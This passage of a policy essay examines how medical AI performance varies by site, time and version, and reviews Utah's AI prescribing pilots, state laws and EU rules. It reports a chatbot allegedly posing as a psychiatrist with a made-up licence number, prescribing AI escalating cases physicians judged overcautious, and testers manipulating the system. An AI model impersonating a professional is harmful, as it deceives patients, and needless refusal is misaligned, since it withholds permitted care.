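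A reviewer might well have questioned the use of billing codes, but probably wouldn't have predicted from review alone how the model would do in Michigan, because Epic's own figures already came from three sites. Prenosis also tested its product at three sites, on 750 people.

### The revised model at five health systems

In 2022, Epic released a second version that each health system can tune or train on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites.

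Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at all four, and this time the results were consistent with Epic's figures. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

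The researchers set the alarm threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1 percent | 6.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.8 percent |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that were right | 13 percent | 26 percent | 25 percent | 20 percent |

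A patient with a score of 20 would therefore set off an alarm in Michigan but not at Emory, and a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. Michigan also had more than twice as much sepsis as MetroHealth, so by the sums above a larger share of its alarms should have been right. The share was smaller because Michigan's specificity was 83 percent and MetroHealth's was 96 percent. Michigan is a specialist centre with a sicker mix of patients, many of whom presumably resemble sepsis cases without having sepsis, and this outweighed the effect of its higher sepsis rate.

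The 60 percent figure favors the model because it excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available. The researchers left them out because Epic says its scores are unreliable under those conditions. These patients were 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of cases.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the model on patients from early 2023 at a fifth system, Mass General Brigham. They then ran it there on 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. That range is wider than the one Epic reported across three sites.

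Those averages also make the model look better than it is. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and it is fairly easy to give a low score to a patient with a minor injury such as a sprained ankle. Under the definition used to train the model, its AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, the group with whom doctors need the most help.

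Performance sometimes carries over well. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a sepsis model from Duke, a large academic system, at a community health system in Ohio. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at four sites, across 205,005 encounters. All the patients were in emergency departments, where sepsis seems easier to predict than on hospital wards. But the result shows that a failure at one new hospital isn't a reason to expect failure at all of them.

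### How quickly performance declines

Some models perform nearly as well when their training data are years old. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, trained a separate version of a model to predict deaths on each year's data from 2008 to 2017, then tested every version on patients from 2018. The AUROC was 0.85 for the version trained on 2008 data and 0.88 for the one trained on 2017 data. The version trained on 2013 data did best, so the newest data aren't always the most useful.

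Vela and colleagues found that performance declined in 91 percent of 128 combinations of models and datasets. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) warns against treating this as the share of medical tools that will decline, since the datasets came from several fields. The figure also measures how often performance fell, not how far, so it is compatible with the mild decline in Hong Kong. The signs that predict death in intensive care probably change little in ten years, while rules about drugs, billing and lawsuits can change abruptly.

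### Rules that differ by place and date

The problem is clearest in law, where rules differ by state and change over time. Someone injured in a car accident generally has one year to sue in Tennessee and six in Maine. Florida cut its limit for most negligence claims from four years to two in March 2023. A chatbot trained mainly on older pages might tell a client in Florida that the limit is four years, and a client who believed it could lose the claim. A chatbot that passed the Uniform Bar Exam could still make this mistake, because the exam tests general principles, not the rules of one state. Similarly, a law firm in Wyoming can infer little about a tool's accuracy on local deadlines from its results on federal or California law.

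Tests of settled law also become outdated when courts change that law. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A research tool that had answered every question about that doctrine correctly could have been wrong the day after the ruling, with thousands of older opinions still supporting its answer.

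The closest measurement comes from Australian medicine, where legislation and government schedules contain many of the rules doctors must follow. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) asked 28 language models 142 questions about these rules, such as which patients qualify for a subsidised drug. The models got between 51.5 and 92.7 percent right. Epstein then repeated the questions with the relevant rule attached. Of the cases where a model failed, 86 percent were wrong without the rule and right with it. On some questions about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health, models that answered wrongly had applied the general Australian rule, an outdated one or a foreign one.

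A real product that looks up the current rule has to find the clause that contains the answer, whereas Epstein supplied that exact clause. Finding the current text may also not be enough. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models updated guidelines covering 1,709 revised recommendations. The models often recognised that the advice had changed but did not apply all of the change. The strongest model recognised changes 20 percentage points more often than it fully applied them.

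An answer that doesn't fully apply the revision can be harmless, for example if it leaves out a minor detail. Two clinicians judged 300 answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and found that 144 were incomplete in this way. Of those, 61 were clinically wrong.

Models seem to be generally weaker on recent knowledge. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested models on about 16,500 medical questions and found that their average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. One likely reason is that less has been written about newer findings.

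Examiners' answers, like models' answers, can be out of date. Epstein had to correct the official answer to a question about rheumatic fever because it didn't match the current guideline, and no second clinician had reviewed the answers. A licensing board that retested models every year would have to update its answer key for every state at least as often.

### When the model changes

A new version can be better on average and still be worse for some users. Suppose the old version handles 800 of 1,000 cases correctly and the new one handles 850. The update may have corrected 50 errors and introduced none, or corrected 150 and introduced 100. If most of the new errors involve kidney patients, a dialysis clinic should keep the old version, even though other clinics should update.

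*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this pattern in updates to several families of language models. The researchers looked for a warning sign, such as the new model's low confidence in an answer, that would identify the answers that had got worse. Different signs worked for different tasks, and none worked for all. A hospital therefore can't safely limit its checks to the answers a new model seems unsure about.

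Average scores don't always rise either. On Epstein's questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 83 percent, up from 73 percent for Opus 4.8, but Qwen 3.8 Max scored 57 percent, down from 65 percent for Qwen 3.7 Max. With so few questions, both differences could be due to chance, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a short exam to approve updates.

The product around a model also matters. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through both the ChatGPT website and the API, the connection software uses to send questions to a model. Researchers mostly test through the API because it is faster, while patients mostly use the website.

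With GPT-5.3, 76 percent of the website's answers and 54 percent of the API's included a request for more information from the patient. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 52 percent for the website and 77 percent for the API. An auditor who used the API would have underestimated how often the first product made such requests and overestimated how often the second did, and exam questions don't test this behaviour. The medical content differed much less than the style, and Pu and colleagues didn't judge which answers were better. They want regulators to make developers give researchers access to the version that patients use.

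### What each kind of check can detect

| Check | A new place | A later date | A new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time clearance | Only if the maker tested at similar places | No | Only if the maker must file again or follows an agreed change plan |
| Yearly exam | Only if it includes local cases | Up to a year late | Up to a year late |
| Validation by the hospital or firm | Yes, with enough cases | Only if repeated | Yes, if done before the switch |
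| Continuous monitoring | Yes, but after use begins | Yes, with a delay | Yes, with a delay |

Only local validation can catch a bad fit with a particular hospital before patients depend on the tool. The silent run at Mass General Brigham is a good model, and Epic itself now recommends local validation. But it requires many patients. If a hospital has 1,000 inpatients a month and 2 percent develop sepsis, it needs five months to collect 100 cases. If the tool catches 60 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent. A rural hospital with 100 inpatients a month would need more than four years, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then.

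Small hospitals could pool their results, but the four health systems above show how much hospitals that seem similar can differ. Law firms are in a worse position because few handle enough similar cases to measure an error rate.

Continuous monitoring needs rules about when to act. In an example plan in *SMART* (2026), a hospital reviews its model every quarter and validates it again if the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10 percent or the AUROC falls below 0.72. Epic's first model would have failed the AUROC test at Michigan in its first quarter. Combining the two triggers is sensible because a tool can rank patients as well as before while its alarms become much less useful, as the alarm example shows. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that a laboratory should plan how to return to the previous version and shouldn't retrain a model until it knows why performance fell.

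According to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), most clinical AI tools in use never get a systematic second evaluation, and hospitals rarely fund one.

### Why monitoring can give the wrong answer

People often find out late whether an AI's work was correct. A radiologist may learn that a mammogram was misread only when the cancer appears a year or more later, and a flaw in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute. The developer may have replaced the model several times by then, so the finding applies to a version nobody uses.

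Successful treatment can make a tool appear less accurate than it is. Suppose a tool flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would become seriously ill without treatment, and misses another 50 who do become ill. Half its alarms are correct, and its sensitivity is 100/150, or 67 percent. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 60 of the 100 illnesses. In the hospital's records, only 40 of the 200 alarms now appear correct, or 20 percent, and sensitivity drops to 40/90, or 44 percent. The hospital might then switch off a tool that is helping to prevent serious illness.

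*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports large errors of this kind in simulations. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40 percent and the measured share of alarms that were correct was off by about 65 percent, even though the model hadn't changed.

They propose a correction. Let *r* be the recorded share of alarms that were right, *A* the share of patients flagged, and *E* the change in the illness rate that the tool caused, which is negative if it prevented illness. The true share is then

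*r* − *E*/*A*

In the example, the tool prevented 60 illnesses and flagged 200 patients, so *E*/*A* is −60/200, or −30 percent, and the true share is 20 + 30 = 50 percent. *E* is hard to estimate because nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how well the treatment works, which requires accounting for every important difference between treated and untreated patients. They have shown that the method works in simulations, where they knew the right answer.

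A hospital could avoid the calculation by hiding the alerts for a random group of patients. This is easy to defend while doctors are still unsure whether a tool helps, but much harder once they depend on it.

Alarms can also bias the records in the tool's favour. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alarm prompts those orders for a patient who didn't need them, the alarm may look correct in the records. The researchers found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after hospitals installed the new version, which suggests that the effect was small at those hospitals.

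### Human professionals vary too

Defenders of AI can fairly reply that doctors also perform differently in different places and at different ages. Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2003) found that breast screening programmes in the United States called women back for more tests about twice as often as those in the United Kingdom, while finding cancer at similar rates. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 studies of doctors' experience and quality of care. In 32 of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure.

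Tsugawa and colleagues (2017) found the same tendency in death rates among older Americans treated by hospital physicians. After adjustment for differences between patients, 10.8 percent of those whose doctor was under 40 died within 30 days, compared with 12.1 percent of those whose doctor was 60 or over. Among doctors who treated many patients, age made no difference. These studies compared different doctors instead of following the same ones over time, so the older doctors may have declined, or they may have trained when medicine was worse. Either way, no one could have seen the difference from their licences.

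This evidence undermines any rule that AI must perform equally well everywhere before anyone may use it. A sepsis tool that does worse at a specialist centre may still be useful if doctors there also find sepsis harder to recognise. The centre should compare the tool with its own staff on the same recent patients.

Human decline is easier to manage in one respect, because doctors decline at different times. Within hours, a bad AI update can affect every hospital that installs it. But a hospital can test a new version on last month's records before switching, and can go back to the old version if the results are worse.

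## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Utah is trying supervised deployment, in which a system does real work while qualified people check every case or a sample. In January 2026 it became the first US state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. The system's company, Doctronic, has a temporary exemption from some state licensing rules, and its physicians are supposed to check fewer decisions as evidence accumulates. In October the state authorised another company's AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne.

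### How the state sets rules aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company that thinks a state rule blocks its AI product can ask the Office for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which relaxes or suspends the rule for that company alone. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign. An agreement initially lasts up to 12 months and can be extended up to twice. The Office can end it at any time for any reason.

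Utah can waive only its own laws. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The trials therefore depend partly on the FDA not intervening, and a later administration could change that position.

The Office says that an agreement is not an endorsement and is mainly meant to find out whether the rule should change. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists four possible long-term models: AI working under a physician, a licence with a "digital residency", evidence from clinical trials, and oversight throughout a model's life. Utah hasn't chosen among them.

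### What Doctronic may do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the text that the parties signed in October 2025, despite its title. It covers 192 drugs, including birth control pills, blood thinners and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic also excluded injectable drugs.

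Suppose a patient is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She proves her identity online and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for any more recent prescription. She then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests she was due to have. If her answers fit the guidelines, the system approves the renewal. If something looks risky, or Surescripts shows a different dose, it passes the case to a Utah-licensed physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system.

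The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with its AI, but its agreement with the state sets no minimum rate. The state was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's system to achieve a physician agreement rate of more than 98 percent in the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent in the next 1,000.

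In its proposal, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study is weak evidence that the system can tell when someone should stop a drug they have taken for years.

### Who answers for a renewal

Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the Office says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for such physicians are "untouched". The signed agreement is more lenient. In it, the Division agreed not to take action against a Doctronic physician for relying on the AI, provided that the physician is only the named prescriber and doesn't deal directly with the patient or another health professional. This matters most after phase 1, when a renewal can reach the pharmacy before any physician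 has seen it. Patients can still sue, but the named physician has much less reason to fear for their licence, and that fear is one of the main arguments for having a licensed human answer for the AI.

The Office also says its agreements require companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to self-insure. The agreement signed in October 2025 has no insurance clause, so the state presumably added the requirement later. Self-insurance protects patients only if the company can afford to pay claims.

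### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase 1. News accounts give agreement figures from 69 to 97 percent because the figures measure different things. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* give the percentages but not the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The table converts the percentages into results per 1,000 requests.

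| AI's decision | Physicians' judgment | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician thought the AI overcautious | 87 |

The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. The first physician accepted 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 percent.

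The 97 percent figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it. The second physician apparently saw only the cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. That makes 91 percent the fairer summary. Neither figure would meet the 98 percent the state requires of Legion, although the two pilots may count agreement differently.

The 69 percent figure is the share of escalations that physicians thought were justified. They considered the rest overcautious, and the Office welcomed that caution in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Physicians would then need to review the changed system.

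About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic analyzed the disagreements and rated the risk to patients as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to manipulate the system, but the Office concluded that its safeguards substantially limited the risk to ordinary users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

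The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company wants the pilot to succeed. They also saw the AI's recommendation, which can lead clinicians to accept a wrong answer, as the mammography experiment with planted errors showed. And they relied on information the AI had collected, so if it failed to ask about dizziness, they could notice the omission but couldn't tell whether the patient was dizzy.

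The Office told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The published percentages aren't enough to confirm this, because the second opinions seem to cover only disputed cases. In about two-thirds of those cases, the second physician disagreed with the first.

The state has since started an independent evaluation, announcing outside evaluators for its health care pilots in October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). It doesn't appear to have published their findings, so the agreement figures still come from the company's own reviews.

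### What 250 clean cases would justify

Suppose physicians reviewed Doctronic's first 250 cases and found no serious errors. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2 percent. At that rate, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 1,200 serious errors.

A clean record would still help rule out a very bad system. If the AI made a serious error in 2 percent of cases, physicians reviewing 250 cases would have a better than 99 percent chance of seeing at least one. A clean record would therefore be enough to let the AI renew an allergy tablet without prior approval, especially as physicians would still review every case in phase 2 and could phone a patient about a mistake. It wouldn't be enough to end full review for drugs that can cause fatal bleeding, because a rare error could easily not occur in so few cases.

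Even if phase 2 produced no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate after 1,250 total cases would be 0.24 percent, or 240 per 100,000 renewals. In phase 3, at least 90 percent of renewals would then receive no routine review.

The original rule was also weak because it counted all the drugs together. Only five of the 192 drugs belong to the class that prevents blood clots. If patients had requested every drug equally often, 250 cases would have included six or seven from that class. Even with no errors in so few cases, the true error rate for that class could still be more than one in three.

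The state has fixed much of this problem. Each group of drugs now moves to phase 2 separately, once 250 prescriptions in the group have been filled and the Office approves. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* described roughly this rule from the start, but the signed agreement counted the first 250 patients regardless of drug. If the new groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches phase 2. The 1.2 percent limit would then apply to each group.

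### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which licenses physicians, learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April 2026 it called on the state to suspend the programme immediately, arguing that people with medical backgrounds should review all such proposals first.

Its main clinical argument is that renewing a prescription means deciding again whether the treatment is right. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment could spend months or years on an outdated or inferior drug. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, points out in a JAMA Health Forum article that physicians also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups (summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). If the AI correctly renews a man's cholesterol drug, he might miss the visit at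 which a doctor would have noticed a suspicious mole. Reviewing the AI's decisions wouldn't reveal that harm, because each decision would be right.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, and that the state had no interest in any company's financial success. Officials said they had consulted practising clinicians before approving the plan, and could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes their conclusion that Doctronic's platform was "operating safely at the standard of care".

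This reply is convincing for phase 1, in which a physician approves every renewal before it goes out, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made that objection in May, warning that human review would become episodic. The claim about the standard of care was also premature, since the Office said in its status report that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions about performance.

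The board did gain influence. It now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office and comments on proposals before approval. Mello, who had criticised the lack of independent evaluation, is on the Office's list of outside advisers.

### The memorandum on health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic's AI could renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not that their kidneys are failing or that a doctor recently diagnosed bipolar disorder. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, considers three responses:

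- refuse renewals unless Doctronic can retrieve the record or the patient accepts a free telehealth appointment
- require Doctronic to recommend one or the other, but let patients decline and record their reasons
- leave the pilot as it was

The Office recommended the second option, arguing that many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record. Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills of many drugs without contacting the prescriber, telehealth doctors often treat people they have never met, and clinicians with a queue of refill requests may look only briefly at each. The Office also worried about shutting out patients without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate.

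The memorandum rightly acknowledges that these comparisons are imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and past records matter most for the long-term conditions that Doctronic handles. The worry about access is also weaker than it looks, because someone with no regular doctor could still qualify under the strict option by accepting one free appointment.

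The least convincing argument is that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. The memorandum names metformin and statins as drugs for which laboratory results are relevant, and both are on the list. The Office also proposed that patients have current laboratory values on file before the AI renews three drugs that prevent clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel). These patients would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days, then twice a year. These requirements for the riskiest drugs are close to the strict option the Office had rejected for the whole list.

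The Office also wanted flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, removed. The state has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache remedies.

Another problem was that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for AI renewals. Its slides for the medical board list clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

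### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah authorised Nolla Health's AI to diagnose mild and moderate acne and prescribe creams and gels for it, such as tretinoin or clindamycin, but not pills. This is a harder task than Doctronic's, which starts after a clinician has made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment. A Nolla user answers questions and scans their face from five angles with a phone. The AI must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

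In the first stage of Utah's acne prescribing pilot with Nolla, two Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy, according to the state's FAQ. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also binds Nolla to a safety protocol. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) correctly rules out only the visit, while *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) wrongly suggests that no doctor is involved.

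ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the company's numbers for each stage. The two physicians review the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians check a 10 percent sample each month, plus every escalation and side effect. To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. According to the FAQ, the AI must also not have missed any case it should have refused.

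One hundred patients without a serious error would put an upper limit of about 3 percent on the rate of such errors, which is weaker evidence than Doctronic's 250 cases would give. But it is reasonable to ask for less evidence here, because a mistaken acne cream usually means irritated skin and wasted money, while a mistaken blood thinner can kill. Having two physicians judge every early case is also a better design than seeking a second opinion only when the first physician objects. The FAQ calls the two physicians independent but doesn't say whether they work for Nolla.

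The state seems to have learned from Doctronic's terms of service. Nolla's agreement bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's authorised outputs. It also provides for auditors vetted by the Office. After a severe adverse event, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to physician review of every case.

### Where the pilots stand in December 2026

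The first 12 months of Doctronic's pilot ended in October 2026. The FAQ said that continuing the pilot would require a new decision, and the Office doesn't appear to have announced one as of early December. The pilot was still in phase 1 about seven months after launch. As far as published accounts show, a physician has checked every Doctronic renewal before the patient received it, so the trial hasn't tested the autonomy that the state suspended its rules to allow.

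KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported in October that the acne pilot's AI was already prescribing for some patients. Nolla says that the first stage will last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. If the first began on October 5, when the company announced the service, physicians are still reviewing every prescription, before or after the patient gets it, and sampling can't start before December 28. Nolla's agreement runs for 12 months from launch. The state doesn't appear to have published any results.

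Utah has also approved pilots by Legion, August AI (prescription renewals) and Expect Fitness (physical therapy). Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the effort. The Office has asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals.

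## What regulators have adopted

Few other states have followed Utah in relaxing their rules for medical AI. Texas opened a programme for testing AI in January 2026, but by July there was no public sign that any company had used it, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). Connecticut has told officials to plan a similar programme by 2028. Most states that passed laws on health AI this year limited what it may do or required people to disclose its use.

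State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on health AI in the first half of 2026. By the end of July, governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them. The total for the year is probably higher, because California and six other states were still in session. None of the laws that Manatt Health describes lets an AI system hold a professional licence, and no state had passed a bill on who is liable for harm caused by AI. Several of the new laws protect a role for humans. For example, Alabama and Minnesota now bar health insurers from denying coverage on the basis of AI alone, and Colorado and Georgia will do so from January 2027.

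Colorado also in effect lets one credential stand in for another, by relying on the FDA's judgment of the devices that agency regulates. In May the state replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one that exempts those devices and most activities of health care providers.

Differences between state laws could affect where AI tools are available. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that if companies face 50 sets of rules, they may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". Some state laws may not last, because a December 2025 presidential order directed the Justice Department to challenge those it considers too burdensome.

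### Laws against posing as a professional

California already barred unlicensed people from using words that imply a health care licence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, lets the state enforce that ban against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such words in its advertising or in what it tells users. The system also may not imply that a licensed human is providing its advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the profession's licensing board can ask a court for an injunction.

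This law is useful because it stops chatbots from gaining patients' trust by claiming a professional title. A chatbot that calls itself a psychologist breaks the law even if its advice is excellent. But the law doesn't authorize anyone to do anything or require evidence about the quality of advice, so a chatbot that discloses it is software can give terrible advice without breaking it.

The California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence* explains how the board will enforce the law. The board plans to examine websites, telehealth platforms and chatbots, and to respond with warning letters, citations or formal discipline. It also tells psychologists to label AI-generated material and check it before use. A psychologist who doesn't check could face allegations of negligence or of helping someone practise without a licence. The duties to label and check go further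 than the law itself, which deals only with false impressions.

Six of the chatbot laws that states passed in 2026 bar chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals. Pennsylvania is seeking the same result under an older law. In May it sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. The state argues that the company itself practised medicine without a licence, so the state doesn't need to prove that a patient was harmed. No court had ruled on the argument when Manatt Health described the case.

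### Limits on AI therapy

Illinois went further in August 2025 with the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. The act bars anyone except licensed professionals from providing or advertising therapy to the public, including therapy delivered by AI over the internet. Therapists may use AI to schedule appointments and write up notes, but if the software records or transcribes sessions, the client must first agree in writing. Therapists may also let AI draft a treatment plan, but they must review and approve it.

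The therapist may not let AI talk with clients therapeutically, make its own decisions about treatment or detect emotions. An automated reply to a client's distressed message at midnight would therefore probably break the law, even if the therapist read it the next morning. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and, after a hearing, can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

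These limits would remain whatever a developer proved about its chatbot, which is hard to defend in the long run. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot for mental health, with 210 adults. Participants with depression who used it reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average. The comparison group was on a waiting list and staff monitored the conversations, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot can replace a therapist or work safely alone. But even if better trials did show that, Illinois would still bar a company from offering it as therapy.

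A ban is much easier to enforce than a performance standard, and some of the people it protects are suicidal. But the Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so the maker of a general chatbot may argue that comforting a depressed user isn't therapy.

In 2026, Colorado and Maine adopted limits like those in Illinois. Vermont's law is more flexible. It generally requires a mental health professional to review and approve any service that involves AI. But it permits medical device software that a professional prescribes or recommends, and it exempts studies overseen by an ethics board. Vermont's approach seems better because it lets researchers gather evidence that might justify a different rule.

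### Medical AI in the European Union

The European Union regulates medical AI as a product, as the FDA does. The manufacturer must put a CE mark on its software to declare that it complies with EU law. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, manufacturers of the lowest-risk software can make this declaration themselves. Other manufacturers need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has appointed to assess products.

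The EU risk class depends on what could happen if a doctor or patient acted on a wrong answer. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. EU guidance puts software that analyses scans to guide treatment of acute stroke in Class III. In the United States, similar software is usually in the middle class and needs only a comparison with an earlier device.

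The manufacturer also has to submit a clinical evaluation. EU guidance divides the evidence for software into three parts. Suppose a company wants to sell a program that assesses moles for melanoma. It first has to show that the features the program measures are associated with melanoma. It then has to show that the program measures them correctly from the photographs it will receive, including blurred ones. Finally, it has to show that the results are accurate and useful for the intended patients. The company can often use existing images and published studies instead of running a new trial, so there may be little evidence on whether the program reduces deaths.

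A certificate lasts up to five years. The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year, and the manufacturer needs its approval for significant changes to the product. The manufacturer must also keep collecting data on the device's performance, report serious incidents and write regular safety reports. A notified body can suspend or withdraw its certificate, and national authorities can order a dangerous product off the market.

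Notified bodies have a conflict of interest because manufacturers choose and pay them. EU lawmakers tightened the rules on notified bodies after the French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while holding a certificate from a German one. Authorities now supervise these bodies more closely, but manufacturers still pay their fees.

The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for "high-risk" AI. A medical AI product generally counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's approval. Its manufacturer will have to use suitable and representative training data, keep automatic logs, state the product's accuracy, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The notified body will check these requirements in the same assessment as the medical ones, so the manufacturer won't need a second certificate.

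The Act also requires makers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine. In the experiments with planted errors, even trained physicians accepted many wrong suggestions, so awareness may not help much.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. As National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains, the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are:

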